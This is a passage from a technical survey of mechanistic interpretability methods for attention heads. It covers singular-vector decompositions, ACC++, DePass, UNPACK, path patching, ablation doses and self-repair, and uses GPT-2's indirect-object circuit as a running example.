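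Luger and colleagues studied one pair of tokens at a time and acknowledge that this would miss any behaviour that depends on tokens competing for attention. For instance, a head could attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores.

### Directions from the head's own weights

Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, provides parts without training an autoencoder. It writes the QK matrix as

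$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,(u_k^{\top}\hat{x}_i)(v_k^{\top}\hat{x}_j).$$

The $u_k$ are perpendicular directions at the destination token, the $v_k$ are perpendicular directions at the source token, and the singular values $\sigma_k$ give the strength of each pair. Each $u_k$ interacts only with the matching $v_k$, so a score in GPT-2 small has 64 terms, with no cross terms and no reconstruction error.

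Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that a few of these terms usually account for the score. They discard as many terms as they can, starting with the lowest, while the discarded terms sum to zero or less. In the worked example, this rule would discard −0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 and keep only 3.0. On 256 indirect-object prompts, it usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. Short passages of ordinary text gave similarly low counts. But the discarded terms can include large negative ones, so the rule is better at identifying what raised a score than what lowered it.

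The number of directions varied with the head's function. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, used mainly one direction, and S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 was an exception to this sparse pattern and used a broad set of directions. Franco and Crovella attribute this to the need to compare two tokens in all their dimensions to recognise that they are identical.

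They also used the directions to find which earlier heads had influenced a score. When they compared everything earlier heads had written at the final "to" with what the name movers read there, many heads appeared important. When they kept only the directions selected by their rule, head 8.6 stood out, which agrees with the published circuit. Removing the part of an earlier head's output that lay in the selected directions lowered the logit difference for almost every connection they tested, and amplifying the same part raised it. These edits barely changed the residual stream. When an edit was confined to a single later head's input, the cosine similarity before and after was generally above 0.999.

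### Comparing a token with its rivals

A direction can contribute a lot to a token's score without affecting the attention weight if it contributes equally to every token's score. Franco and Crovella (2025) address this problem in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. Their method, attention-causal communication (ACC), looks for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest set of directions that caused a head to attend to a token. The head would not have attended there if those components had not written in those directions.

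The softmax makes this hard to calculate, so they replace it with a linear measure. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the same work, define relative attention as a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens:

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{r\neq j}s_{ir},$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. Because relative attention is linear, it splits into exact contributions in the same way as the score, and anything that raises all scores equally cancels out. It is always positive when the attention weight exceeds $1/m$, the weight under uniform attention. (A weight above $1/m$ means that $e^{s_{ij}}$ is greater than the average of the other exponentials, and that average is never below the exponential of the average score.)

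The converse is false, because averaging the rivals' scores can hide a single high one. Suppose a token has a score of 2, one rival has 5 and eight others have −3. The token's relative attention is +4.1, but its weight is only 0.05, half of what it would get under uniform attention. This problem doesn't arise in the example with a single rival, where relative attention is the score difference of 2.0, which determines the weight.

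Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, therefore returned to the actual attention weight. Their revised method, ACC++, works in three steps:

1. It combines every earlier component with every singular direction. For the destination side of head 9.9, that makes 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidates, each with its own contribution to the score of every source token.
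2. It ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients. This means averaging the gradient over 64 steps as all the scores rise together from zero to their actual values. A single gradient at the end could be misleading because of saturation.
3. It removes candidates from the top of the list, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. For the indirect-object prompts this was 2.5 times the uniform weight, or 0.19 for a prompt of 13 tokens.

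The same procedure then finds the source-side candidates, and repeating it for earlier heads produces a circuit for a single prompt from one forward pass, without a counterfactual. ACC++ produced much smaller circuits than ACC on the indirect-object task:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
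| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The removals in the third step happen inside one head's calculation, so they test what determined that head's attention, not the model's answer. In separate experiments, removing the selected signals from the running model also affected task performance, much more than removing random signals did. The overlap with published circuits was about the same as for ACC.

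Franco and colleagues also asked a language model to describe each signal, meaning what one component wrote in the chosen directions. They counted a description as successful if a judging model accepted it more often for texts with a strong signal than for random texts, by a statistically significant margin. Descriptions succeeded for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This lenient criterion distinguishes signals from noise but does not guarantee that a description is precise.

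The descriptions suggest that head 9.9 finds the right name in different ways depending on the order of the names. When the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair. That cue doesn't help when the indirect object comes first, like "Alice" in the running example. For those prompts, the signals were more general cues about parallel or repeated structure.

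ACC++ still depends on a threshold that its developers set by inspecting typical attention weights. It also can't determine what caused an MLP to write a signal.

### Do singular vectors correspond to features?

The decomposition into 64 terms is exact for any matrix, even a random one, so its exactness isn't evidence that the directions mean anything. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigated whether they do in a small artificial model whose features could be observed directly. The model represented 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its one attention head was trained to attend when one feature was present at the destination and another at the source. The trained QK matrix had a single large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along those two features. In a larger version with 20 such feature pairs, singular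 vectors aligned with every pair.

They also proved that in the one-pair case the alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Features in real models are less evenly spread. When they made their artificial features about as uneven as the most extreme case they had measured in GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so they tested a prediction instead. If singular vectors align with features, and few relevant features are present, then a few singular directions should account for a head's relative attention. In Pythia-160M, one to four directions were typically enough for the heads involved in the indirect-object task, and this concentration emerged during training. It disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values,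 so a few large singular values could not have produced it. The biggest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values.

This is good evidence that trained heads use these particular directions, but only indirect evidence that each direction represents one concept. A head may respond to more features than it has dimensions, and when this happened in the artificial model, some features shared directions. The sign of each direction is also ambiguous, since reversing both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves their product unchanged. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) therefore interprets the positive and negative sides of each of the top three singular vectors as separate features. Using only the top three could miss directions with small singular values, such as those that mattered in Pythia.

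A behaviour can also involve more than one head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into components that can span several heads. One pair of query and key components was strongest in the model's main previous-token head but also appeared to help other heads attend to recent tokens. Decomposing each head's QK matrix separately would split this shared mechanism into pieces that look unrelated.

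### Features defined in advance

A researcher who already suspects that a head uses a certain feature can look for it directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect queries and keys from many prompts and sort them into pairs that match on the feature and pairs that don't. They then subtract one average from the other:

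$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top}\mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top}\mid \text{no match}].$$

If everything else about the two groups is the same on average, only the feature's contribution remains in $\Delta C$. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions that represent the feature in the queries and in the keys. The method defines the rank of $\Delta C$ as the number of directions needed to capture 99% of its squared size. In heads trained on artificial data with two known variables, the method recovered the correct ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When the head had too few, the variables shared dimensions and the method failed to separate them.

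Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct on prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and ask which box holds one of them. A head can find the right box by the object's position in the list or by its identity. Heads usually used two or three directions for position and nine or ten for identity. Swapping the keys of two boxes in both sets of directions moved most of the attention from the correct box to the other, while swapping either set alone moved only some. Random directions had negligible effects. In another test, heads that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits, used one direction for each of five categories. Swapping those five directions moved much but not all of the attention, so the heads must also have used something else.

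The same directions split each attention score into a part due to position, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the position part favoured one wrong box and the identity part favoured another. The final attention weights can hide such errors. Where the two sets of directions overlap, the shared part is counted under whichever feature the researcher subtracts first. Any feature the researcher did not test appears only in the remainder.

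## How is credit followed through many layers to the input tokens?

The attention score explains why a name mover attends to "Alice", and the head's output can be divided among the positions it reads from. But the vector at a position doesn't represent only the token there, because each layer can add information from earlier positions. By the middle layers, the vector at the second "Bob" also indicates that the name has occurred before. (The first "Alice" in the running example is an exception, because no token precedes it.) To learn which words of a prompt were responsible for an answer, researchers have to follow the credit from each position back through the earlier layers to the embeddings.

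### Attention weights are a poor guide

The simplest approach uses the attention weights themselves. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), for example, treats each weight as the proportion of information that one token retrieves from another. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), Konda found that relying on them can be misleading. Konda's two-layer transformer receives 128 numbers describing an elliptic curve and predicts with about 99% accuracy whether the curve has finitely many rational points (rank 0) or infinitely many (rank 1).

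In runs on rank-1 curves, Konda replaced the residual stream at one position at a time with its value from a run on a rank-0 curve. Position 31 had the largest effect, restoring an average of 3.4% of the difference between the two outputs over 200 pairs, but the head that Konda used for comparison gave this position a weight below 0.01. It gave position 11 a weight of 0.101, although patching that position had an effect below 1%.

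The comparison covers only one of the model's eight heads, so another head may have attended to position 31. The effects are also small, because the model combines evidence from many positions. Still, position 11 was among the most attended in every layer but wasn't among the ten most influential. Attention was a better guide to the general pattern. In 50 independently trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime-numbered positions, which carry most of the relevant information, than to composite ones.

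Even an accurate measure of how much a head takes from a position would not identify which input token the information originally came from. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model lists of numbers in which the differences between neighbours eventually repeat. They trained linear regressions to predict these differences from the residual stream. From about layer 7, the vector at a number's position also contained the difference from the previous number. That difference depends on both numbers, so the position must have received information from the earlier one.

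### Information Flow Routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start from the final vector at the last token and work backwards. This vector is a sum of parts, $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, and each part's importance depends on how close it is to the whole:

$$\text{share}(z_j) = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j\rVert_1,\ 0\big).$$

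Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, so $p_j$ is how much this sum shrinks when the part is removed. In an attention layer, the parts are what each head takes from each source position, plus the existing residual stream. The algorithm keeps the parts whose share exceeds a threshold, moves to the positions and layers they came from, and repeats the calculation.

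The method keeps the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed, and treats each MLP's output as a single part. The shares at each step are never negative and add up to one. Suppose three parts contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a number, which is therefore 2. The first two parts each get a 50% share, and the third, which opposes the total, gets 0%. The contribution of 3 gets no more than the contribution of 1 because it overshoots the total.

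A share also measures similarity to the vector at that step, not influence on the choice between "Alice" and "Bob". A head that suppresses the right answer can therefore get a positive share, just like one that promotes it. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026), which applies the method to models of written music, adds up all heads' contributions from one position before computing the share. Opposite vectors from different heads then cancel, whereas the original method gives each head its own share.

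The method is fast because it needs only one forward pass. Ferrando and Voita processed 50 prompts of the indirect-object task in 5 seconds. They compare this with the 8 minutes reported for ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits by patching connections one after another.

The routes in GPT-2 small consisted largely of heads from the published circuit, along with several heads that appeared for nearly every prompt. These general-purpose heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three different names. The choice of comparison prompt affected the results in another task, where the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Changing the starting year to one ending in 01, as earlier researchers had done, hardly altered which heads appeared. When the year ended in 00 instead, the heads known to compare years became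 less important. Ferrando and Voita consider this dependence on the comparison prompt a weakness of patching, but their own method shares it when they use it to compare prompts.

### DePass

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, follow the information forwards. They represent the vector at each position as a sum of one part per input token. At the embedding layer, position $i$ contains only the part for token $i$. The model's layers then update all the parts separately, using the attention weights, normalisation scales and neuron activations from an ordinary run. If $\hat{p}_{j,m}$ is the normalised part at position $j$ that came from token $m$, an attention layer computes

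$$p_{i,m} \leftarrow p_{i,m} + \sum_h\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}^{h}\,W_{OV}^{h}\,\hat{p}_{j,m}.$$

This step is exact when the weights are fixed, but MLPs aren't linear and need another rule. Hong and colleagues measure how much each part contributes to an MLP neuron's input, then divide the neuron's output according to a softmax of these contributions. Contributions of 3, 1 and −2 would receive 88%, 12% and 0.6% of the output. The part that lowered the neuron's input still gets a positive share, and a part that contributed nothing would get a larger share than that.

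The softmax rule has no theoretical justification, but it performed better than two linear rules. When Hong and colleagues masked the 10% of tokens that each rule scored highest in factual prompts, the probability that Llama-2-7B gave to the right answer changed by 81% with the softmax rule, and by 65% and 59% with the linear rules.

The parts always add up to the original vector, so the token scores add up to the answer's logit. For "The capital of France is", "capital" contributed 8.9 to the logit of "Paris" and "France" contributed 5.1. But "capital" also contributed 6.0 to the logit of "known", another plausible continuation, while "France" contributed only 1.8. Subtracting the scores shows that "France" did slightly more to favour "Paris" over "known", by 3.3 to 2.9. The average attention weights were the same for both answers because they don't depend on which answer is being explained.

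The method also shows that a feature's activation at one position can come mostly from a different token. In a text about climate change and urban planning, a sparse autoencoder feature for climate change had an activation of 15.7 at the word "change". The token "climate" contributed 16.5 and "change" only 0.6, while other tokens had a negative effect. The feature was also active 20 tokens later, at "environmental", where "climate" again made the largest contribution.

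To test whether this distinction is useful, Hong and colleagues inserted false statements before factual questions. An earlier method, TACS, uses linear classifiers to find positions that look untruthful and removes the tokens there. DePass traces the classifiers' signal back to the input tokens that produced it, and removes the same number of tokens. For Llama-2-7B, the false statements lowered accuracy on the CounterFact dataset from 57.5% to 10.2%. Removing the tokens chosen by TACS raised accuracy to 25.7%, and removing those chosen by DePass raised it to 43.1%.

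DePass did better than TACS in 10 of 12 comparisons across six models and two datasets. The exceptions were the two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The smaller Qwen2 model's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 51.9% with DePass and 60.1% with TACS.

DePass can also start from other parts, such as neurons. Scoring the 11,008 neurons of one MLP layer in Llama-2-7B took 7.2 seconds, compared with 321 seconds for removing them one at a time. The main drawback is memory use. If every position keeps one part per token, a 1,000-token prompt requires a million vectors in each layer, so the parts of a long prompt have to be processed in groups.

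### Tokens that influence where a head attends

Freezing the attention weights leaves out every effect that passes through the pattern route. In the running example, the second "Bob" matters largely because the S-inhibition heads use it to turn the name movers' attention away from "Bob", and DePass gives the token no credit for this.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trace the two routes separately in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output using a few active features. They then hold the attention weights fixed and trace credit through the values and transcoders. Finally, they choose the attention scores that mattered, split each into pairs of features, and trace those features back in the same way.

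For example, when GPT-2 small sees "WebM" and later "Web", it predicts "M". The first step traced most of the activation of a feature promoting "M" to the earlier "M". The second step traced the attention to that position to a match between "Web" and a feature indicating that the previous token was "Web". The two steps explain what the model copied and how it found it, but they don't combine these into a single explanation. The method also can't explain the features' reconstruction errors.

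Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, combine both routes into one score per token. Their method, UNPACK, works backwards from the answer:

1. It starts with direct logit attribution at the last token, which gives each component its credit.
2. It divides a head's credit among source positions, using the attention weights and the direction of what the head takes from each position.
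3. It passes the credit for each source position to earlier components through three branches of equal weight, according to what they contributed to the head's keys, queries and values. The query branch continues at the destination token, and the other two at the source token.
4. It treats the neurons of an MLP in a similar way and repeats the process until all credit reaches the embeddings.

UNPACK uses the activations, attention weights and normalisation scales of a single run. Its rule for dividing credit can give negative shares, unlike those of the other two methods. When contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum can therefore give very large shares, which would compound from layer to layer. For example, contributions of 3, 1 and −2 would get shares of 150%, 50% and −100%. To limit this, UNPACK never divides by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, which is 4.8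 here. The shares become 62.5%, 20.8% and −41.7%, which add up to only 41.7%, so credit is not conserved where the limit applies. It is conserved everywhere else.

In a test on ten prompts, the ranking of the names was stable for limits from 0.2 to 2.0, but the right name's average share of the credit rose from 22% to 42%. The order of the tokens is therefore more reliable than the size of their scores.

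### How well UNPACK works

Chen and colleagues tested six variants of UNPACK on 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small. The best variant gave the right name the most credit on 97% of the prompts. It divides an attention layer's credit among sources according to how well each one matches the layer's output. Two other variants that used all three branches succeeded on 51% and 64% of the prompts, and three that used only the key branch succeeded on 1% to 21%.

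Much of the difference comes from the first token in the text, which often receives attention by default. If this token is left out, all the three-branch variants rank the right name first on at least 98% of the prompts. *ADAG* (2026) reports a similar problem in Llama 3.1 8B, where the first token received most of the attribution in later layers. It also excludes that token from its results.

A high score for the right name is also weak evidence, since a method that only detected copying would find it too. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated the credit for the wrong answer, the repeated name. In the running example, both occurrences of "Bob" could support the answer "Bob" through copying, but the second one also triggers the mechanism that suppresses it. For comparison, they used prompts with three different names and calculated the credit that the third name gave to itself as the answer.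 The figures are percentages of all positive credit:

| Model | First mention | Second mention | Third name in comparison prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 small | 22.2 | 7.3 | 23.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 26.2 | 1.5 | 30.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 48.8 | −18.1 | 19.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 41.3 | −39.6 | 15.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.1 | 3.4 | 32.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 33.9 | −29.3 | 14.7 |

In every model, the second mention received much less credit than the first. A simple preference for copying can't explain this, because the two mentions are the same word in the same prompt.

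UNPACK also recovered three known connections in GPT-2 small. In the query branch of the name movers, the highest-ranked S-inhibition head had a median rank of 1 among earlier heads. The duplicate-token heads ranked first in the value branch of the S-inhibition heads, and the previous-token heads ranked third in the key branch of the induction heads. This test used knowledge of the published circuit to choose which branch to examine. Without that choice, early heads and MLPs can rank highly just because many paths pass through them.

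It isn't clear how much the direction of the information matters after the first step. Chen and colleagues write in their main text that deeper steps divide a head's credit according to attention weight alone, which would bring back the weakness of raw attention, but the formulas in their appendix also include a direction at these steps.

The full token scores have been tested only on the indirect-object task, and Chen and colleagues did not check them by changing the tokens. They did test the scores for single connections on ordinary text, using five Pythia models. They removed individual components from the inputs of later attention layers or MLPs and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the scores and the drop in performance averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. These results support the scores for single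 connections, but errors could still build up when many connections are followed in sequence.

The method needs one forward pass but requires considerable computation afterwards. The number of scores grows as $L^2Hn$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads per layer and $n$ the number of tokens. Chen and colleagues expect that models above 10 billion parameters may need further shortcuts.

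### Combining patching with attention

Some researchers use patching to measure a head's effect and then use attention to divide it among source positions. In their study of number sequences, Chowdhury and colleagues patched each head's output at the last token and recorded the change $\lambda$ in the probability of the expected number. They then scored each source position $t$ by

$$\lambda\, a_t\,\lVert v_t\rVert_2,$$

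averaged over 100 sequences, where $a_t$ is the attention weight and $\lVert v_t\rVert_2$ the length of the value vector.

The length corrects for heavily attended tokens with small value vectors, but it has no sign or direction. Two positions with equal weights and equally long value vectors get the same score, even if one supports the expected number and the other opposes it. The length is also measured before the output matrix is applied, and that matrix may transmit one value vector strongly and another hardly at all.

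The five highest-scoring positions included the last number in the sequence, the number where the differences begin to repeat, and position 27, which holds the difference the model needs to add. In a separate experiment, patching the residual stream one position at a time showed a sharp effect at position 27. The evidence that the position where the repetition begins matters comes mainly from its score. Because position 27 stores the difference between two numbers, its high score doesn't mean that the number there was important by itself.

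### Removing a reasoning step

The same problem arises when a model writes out its reasoning and researchers want to know which earlier steps influenced a later one. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, answer this by deleting each step from the text, running the model again and measuring the change in the later step's log probability. This takes about one forward pass per step. They also tried a cheaper version, which sets the attention weights on the deleted step $U$ to zero and rescales the others so that they still add up to one:

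$$a_j' = \frac{a_j}{1-\sum_{k\in U}a_k}\quad\text{for } j\notin U.$$

If three steps have total weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first and rescaling the others to sum to 1 gives 0.6 and 0.4. Recomputing the softmax without the deleted tokens would give the same weights, as long as the other scores stay the same. But this calculation doesn't remove any information from the deleted step that the keys and values of later steps may already contain.

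To compare the methods, Wei and colleagues deleted the steps each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the total, and measured how much the later step's log probability fell. They scored each method by the area under the resulting curve, where larger is better. On grade-school mathematics problems, the attention method scored 107 and real deletion scored 231 for a reasoning model based on Llama-8B. For the other three models, the attention method's score was 35% to 47% of real deletion's.

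Ignored indirect effects are only one possible reason for this gap. The attention method changed a single layer and skipped all later attention layers. The test also used real deletion, which favours the method that also uses real deletion.

*Tokengeist* (2026) gives more direct evidence that following indirect routes matters. It traces information through long conversations with AI agents by finding the sources of each intermediate message, then the sources of those sources. On one dataset, this raised the share of correct sources found from 39.8% to 76.5%, even with a method that compared only the texts' meanings and used nothing from inside the model. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a similar approach for reasoning models, FlashTrace, which follows credit through the generated tokens for a limited number of steps.

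## What does replacing or removing a component measure?

Masking attention to a reasoning step and deleting the step before rerunning the model are both ways of removing it, but masking gave much lower scores. Similarly, an attention head's measured effect depends on what replaces its output, which run receives the replacement, and which later components can change in response.

### Zeros, averages and counterfactual values

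Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on unrelated text. Counterfactual patching uses its output on a matched prompt with a different answer.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference on the clean prompt, 1 on the counterfactual prompt, and 2 on average over a balanced set of such prompts. If the outputs of later components don't change, zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 3, counterfactual patching by 2, and mean ablation by 1. Zero ablation has the largest effect because it also removes what the head adds regardless of which name is correct.

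Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. For an activation with the value $a$ on the clean prompt and $a'$ on the counterfactual one, a replacement $v$ has the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}.$$

A dose of +1 keeps the clean value, −1 inserts the counterfactual value, and 0 inserts their midpoint. In the example, mean ablation has a dose of 0 and zero ablation has a dose of −2, which goes beyond the counterfactual value. If the head had added 2.1 and 1.9 on the two prompts, zero ablation would have had a dose of −20. Zeroing a head over a whole dataset therefore applies a different dose to every prompt pair, and the experimenter doesn't choose these doses. Mean ablation has a dose near 0 on average, but its dose can be far from 0 for a pair whose two values are close together.

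### Which run receives the patch

Patching a counterfactual value into the clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary for the answer. Patching a clean value into the counterfactual run tests whether that value is enough to restore the answer. The two tests can identify different components.

Take a component C that reads from two earlier components, A and B. In an AND circuit, C produces the right answer only if A and B both have their clean values. In an OR circuit, one clean value is enough. Patching A alone then has these results:

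| Circuit | Counterfactual A in the clean run | Clean A in the counterfactual run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Answer lost | Nothing restored |
| OR | Nothing lost | Answer restored |

The same holds for B. Patching into the clean run finds A and B in the AND circuit but misses both in the OR circuit. Patching into the counterfactual run does the reverse. Patching in either direction finds C, because C's output already combines those of A and B. For the same reason, a late component can restore the whole answer by itself even if earlier components did part of the computation.

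An induction head resembles an AND circuit because it needs matching information in its query and its keys. A name mover and its backup resemble an OR circuit.

The two directions disagree because A's effect depends on the state of B. They would agree if A and B simply added to the metric. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect measured by activation patching generally includes such interactions, not just the contribution of one component. It also proves that the interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, and that they are negligible when the model is nearly linear between the two.

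A patch can also appear to partly restore the answer without adding any information about it. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the counterfactual run, a patch that only destroys all information about the names brings the counterfactual run to 0, which counts as restoring half the difference.

### Direct effects, total effects and single routes

All the patches so far measure total effects, because they also change the outputs of later heads and MLPs. To measure a head's direct effect, the experimenter holds the outputs of all later components at their clean values, so only the head's term in the final sum changes.

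Path patching isolates one route between two components. For example, to test whether S-inhibition head 8.6 affects the answer through the query of name mover 9.9, one can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the outputs of head 8.6.
2. Take the residual stream $x$ that head 9.9 reads on the clean prompt, and exchange only the contribution of head 8.6: $x \leftarrow x + o_{8.6}^{\text{cf}} - o_{8.6}$. Compute the query of head 9.9 from the result.
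3. Run the clean prompt again with this query in head 9.9, let everything after that head respond, and measure the change in the metric.

Head 9.9's keys and values stay unchanged, and so do all other components that read from head 8.6. If the later component is the unembedding instead of a head, path patching gives the direct effect.

Papers do not always use the terms "direct effect" and "total effect" consistently. Ordinary activation patching measures a total effect, because later components respond to the patch. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead describes it as a measure of direct effects and contrasts it with path patching.

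### Self-repair

A component's total effect can be smaller than its direct effect, even though removing the component also deprives later components of information. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave factual prompts to a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top answer's logit with the drop in that logit after resample ablation. For most prompts and layers, the direct contribution was larger.

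In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. It also made some late MLPs lower the answer's logit less than they had before. The model learned these backups even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and could otherwise have explained them.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads on ordinary text and measured self-repair, which they define as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the logit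 rose when they removed a head that had supported the correct token.

The backup name movers that Wang and colleagues discovered are one source of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda gave these backup heads the residual stream that the regular name movers read, and the backups began to copy names. Both groups therefore seem to respond to the same signal, and the earlier heads' output seems to normally suppress the later heads.

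Erasure has a similar effect without any backup. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, they looked at the tokens to which one late head contributed most. On more than 40% of these, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

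Even the final normalisation can compensate. Let $z$ be the right token's logit, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ the normalisation scale before and after the ablation, and $\Delta D$ the change in the head's direct effect. If no later head or MLP changes its output, then

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)z + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta D.$$

Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the remaining contributions grow by a factor of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, which is less than half the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. The logit difference is less sensitive, because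 the same factor would add only 0.07 to a difference of 3.5.

The choice of replacement also affects how often the scale shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the scale shrank in 91% of cases after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. For another head, which had only normalisation after it, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit when the head had been supporting that token.

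### Does compensation switch on?

The word "backup" suggests a component that becomes active when another one fails. A single ablation can't test this, because a component that switches on only past a threshold can look the same after a deletion as one that responds in proportion to every change. Ahmad and colleagues therefore applied a range of doses.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the difference between the two answers. They varied these core neurons and measured how much later neurons and other directions contributed to the answer at each level. The contributions followed nearly straight lines between the clean and counterfactual values, whereas a switch would produce a flat line followed by a rise.

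Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, the contribution to the right answer increased as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at doses between them, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same rule, and all seven counteracted the change.

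Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is mostly the release of an opposition that already exists in the clean run. This explanation fits erasure well. The evidence for other kinds of self-repair is more limited, because most of it comes from one true-or-false task, and the researchers had selected directions that promote or suppress words related to truth. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in their experiments, perhaps because exchanging a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas removing a head usually does.

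### A small total effect can be correct

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. Both descriptions can be true because they answer different questions. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Someone deciding which heads to delete from a model needs the 0.2, while someone explaining how the model reached its original answer needs the 0.5 that the head added directly to the logit. The total effect is misleading only if it is read as a measure of what the head did in the unaltered run.

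Self-repair is a smaller problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects. Rushing and Nanda point out that it is usually incomplete and that a few heads tend to have much larger effects than the rest, so these heads stand out even after losing much of their measured effect. Self-repair is more likely to hide heads near the cutoff, and it would hide any head whose removal it fully compensated for.

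### Ranking by attribution, then testing sets

If heads can compensate for each other, testing them one at a time may miss an important group. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) uses direct attribution to narrow down the candidates, then tests heads in sets with two kinds of replacement.

Li and colleagues gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, each B or C, and measured its preference between two answer words, "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. They wanted to explain how much the difference between the two words' logits changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They ranked the model's 384 heads by the change in their direct contribution, kept 192, and reduced these to 48 by intervening on each head separately. They then built sets of up to 12 heads, adding one at a time and testing the whole set at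 each step.

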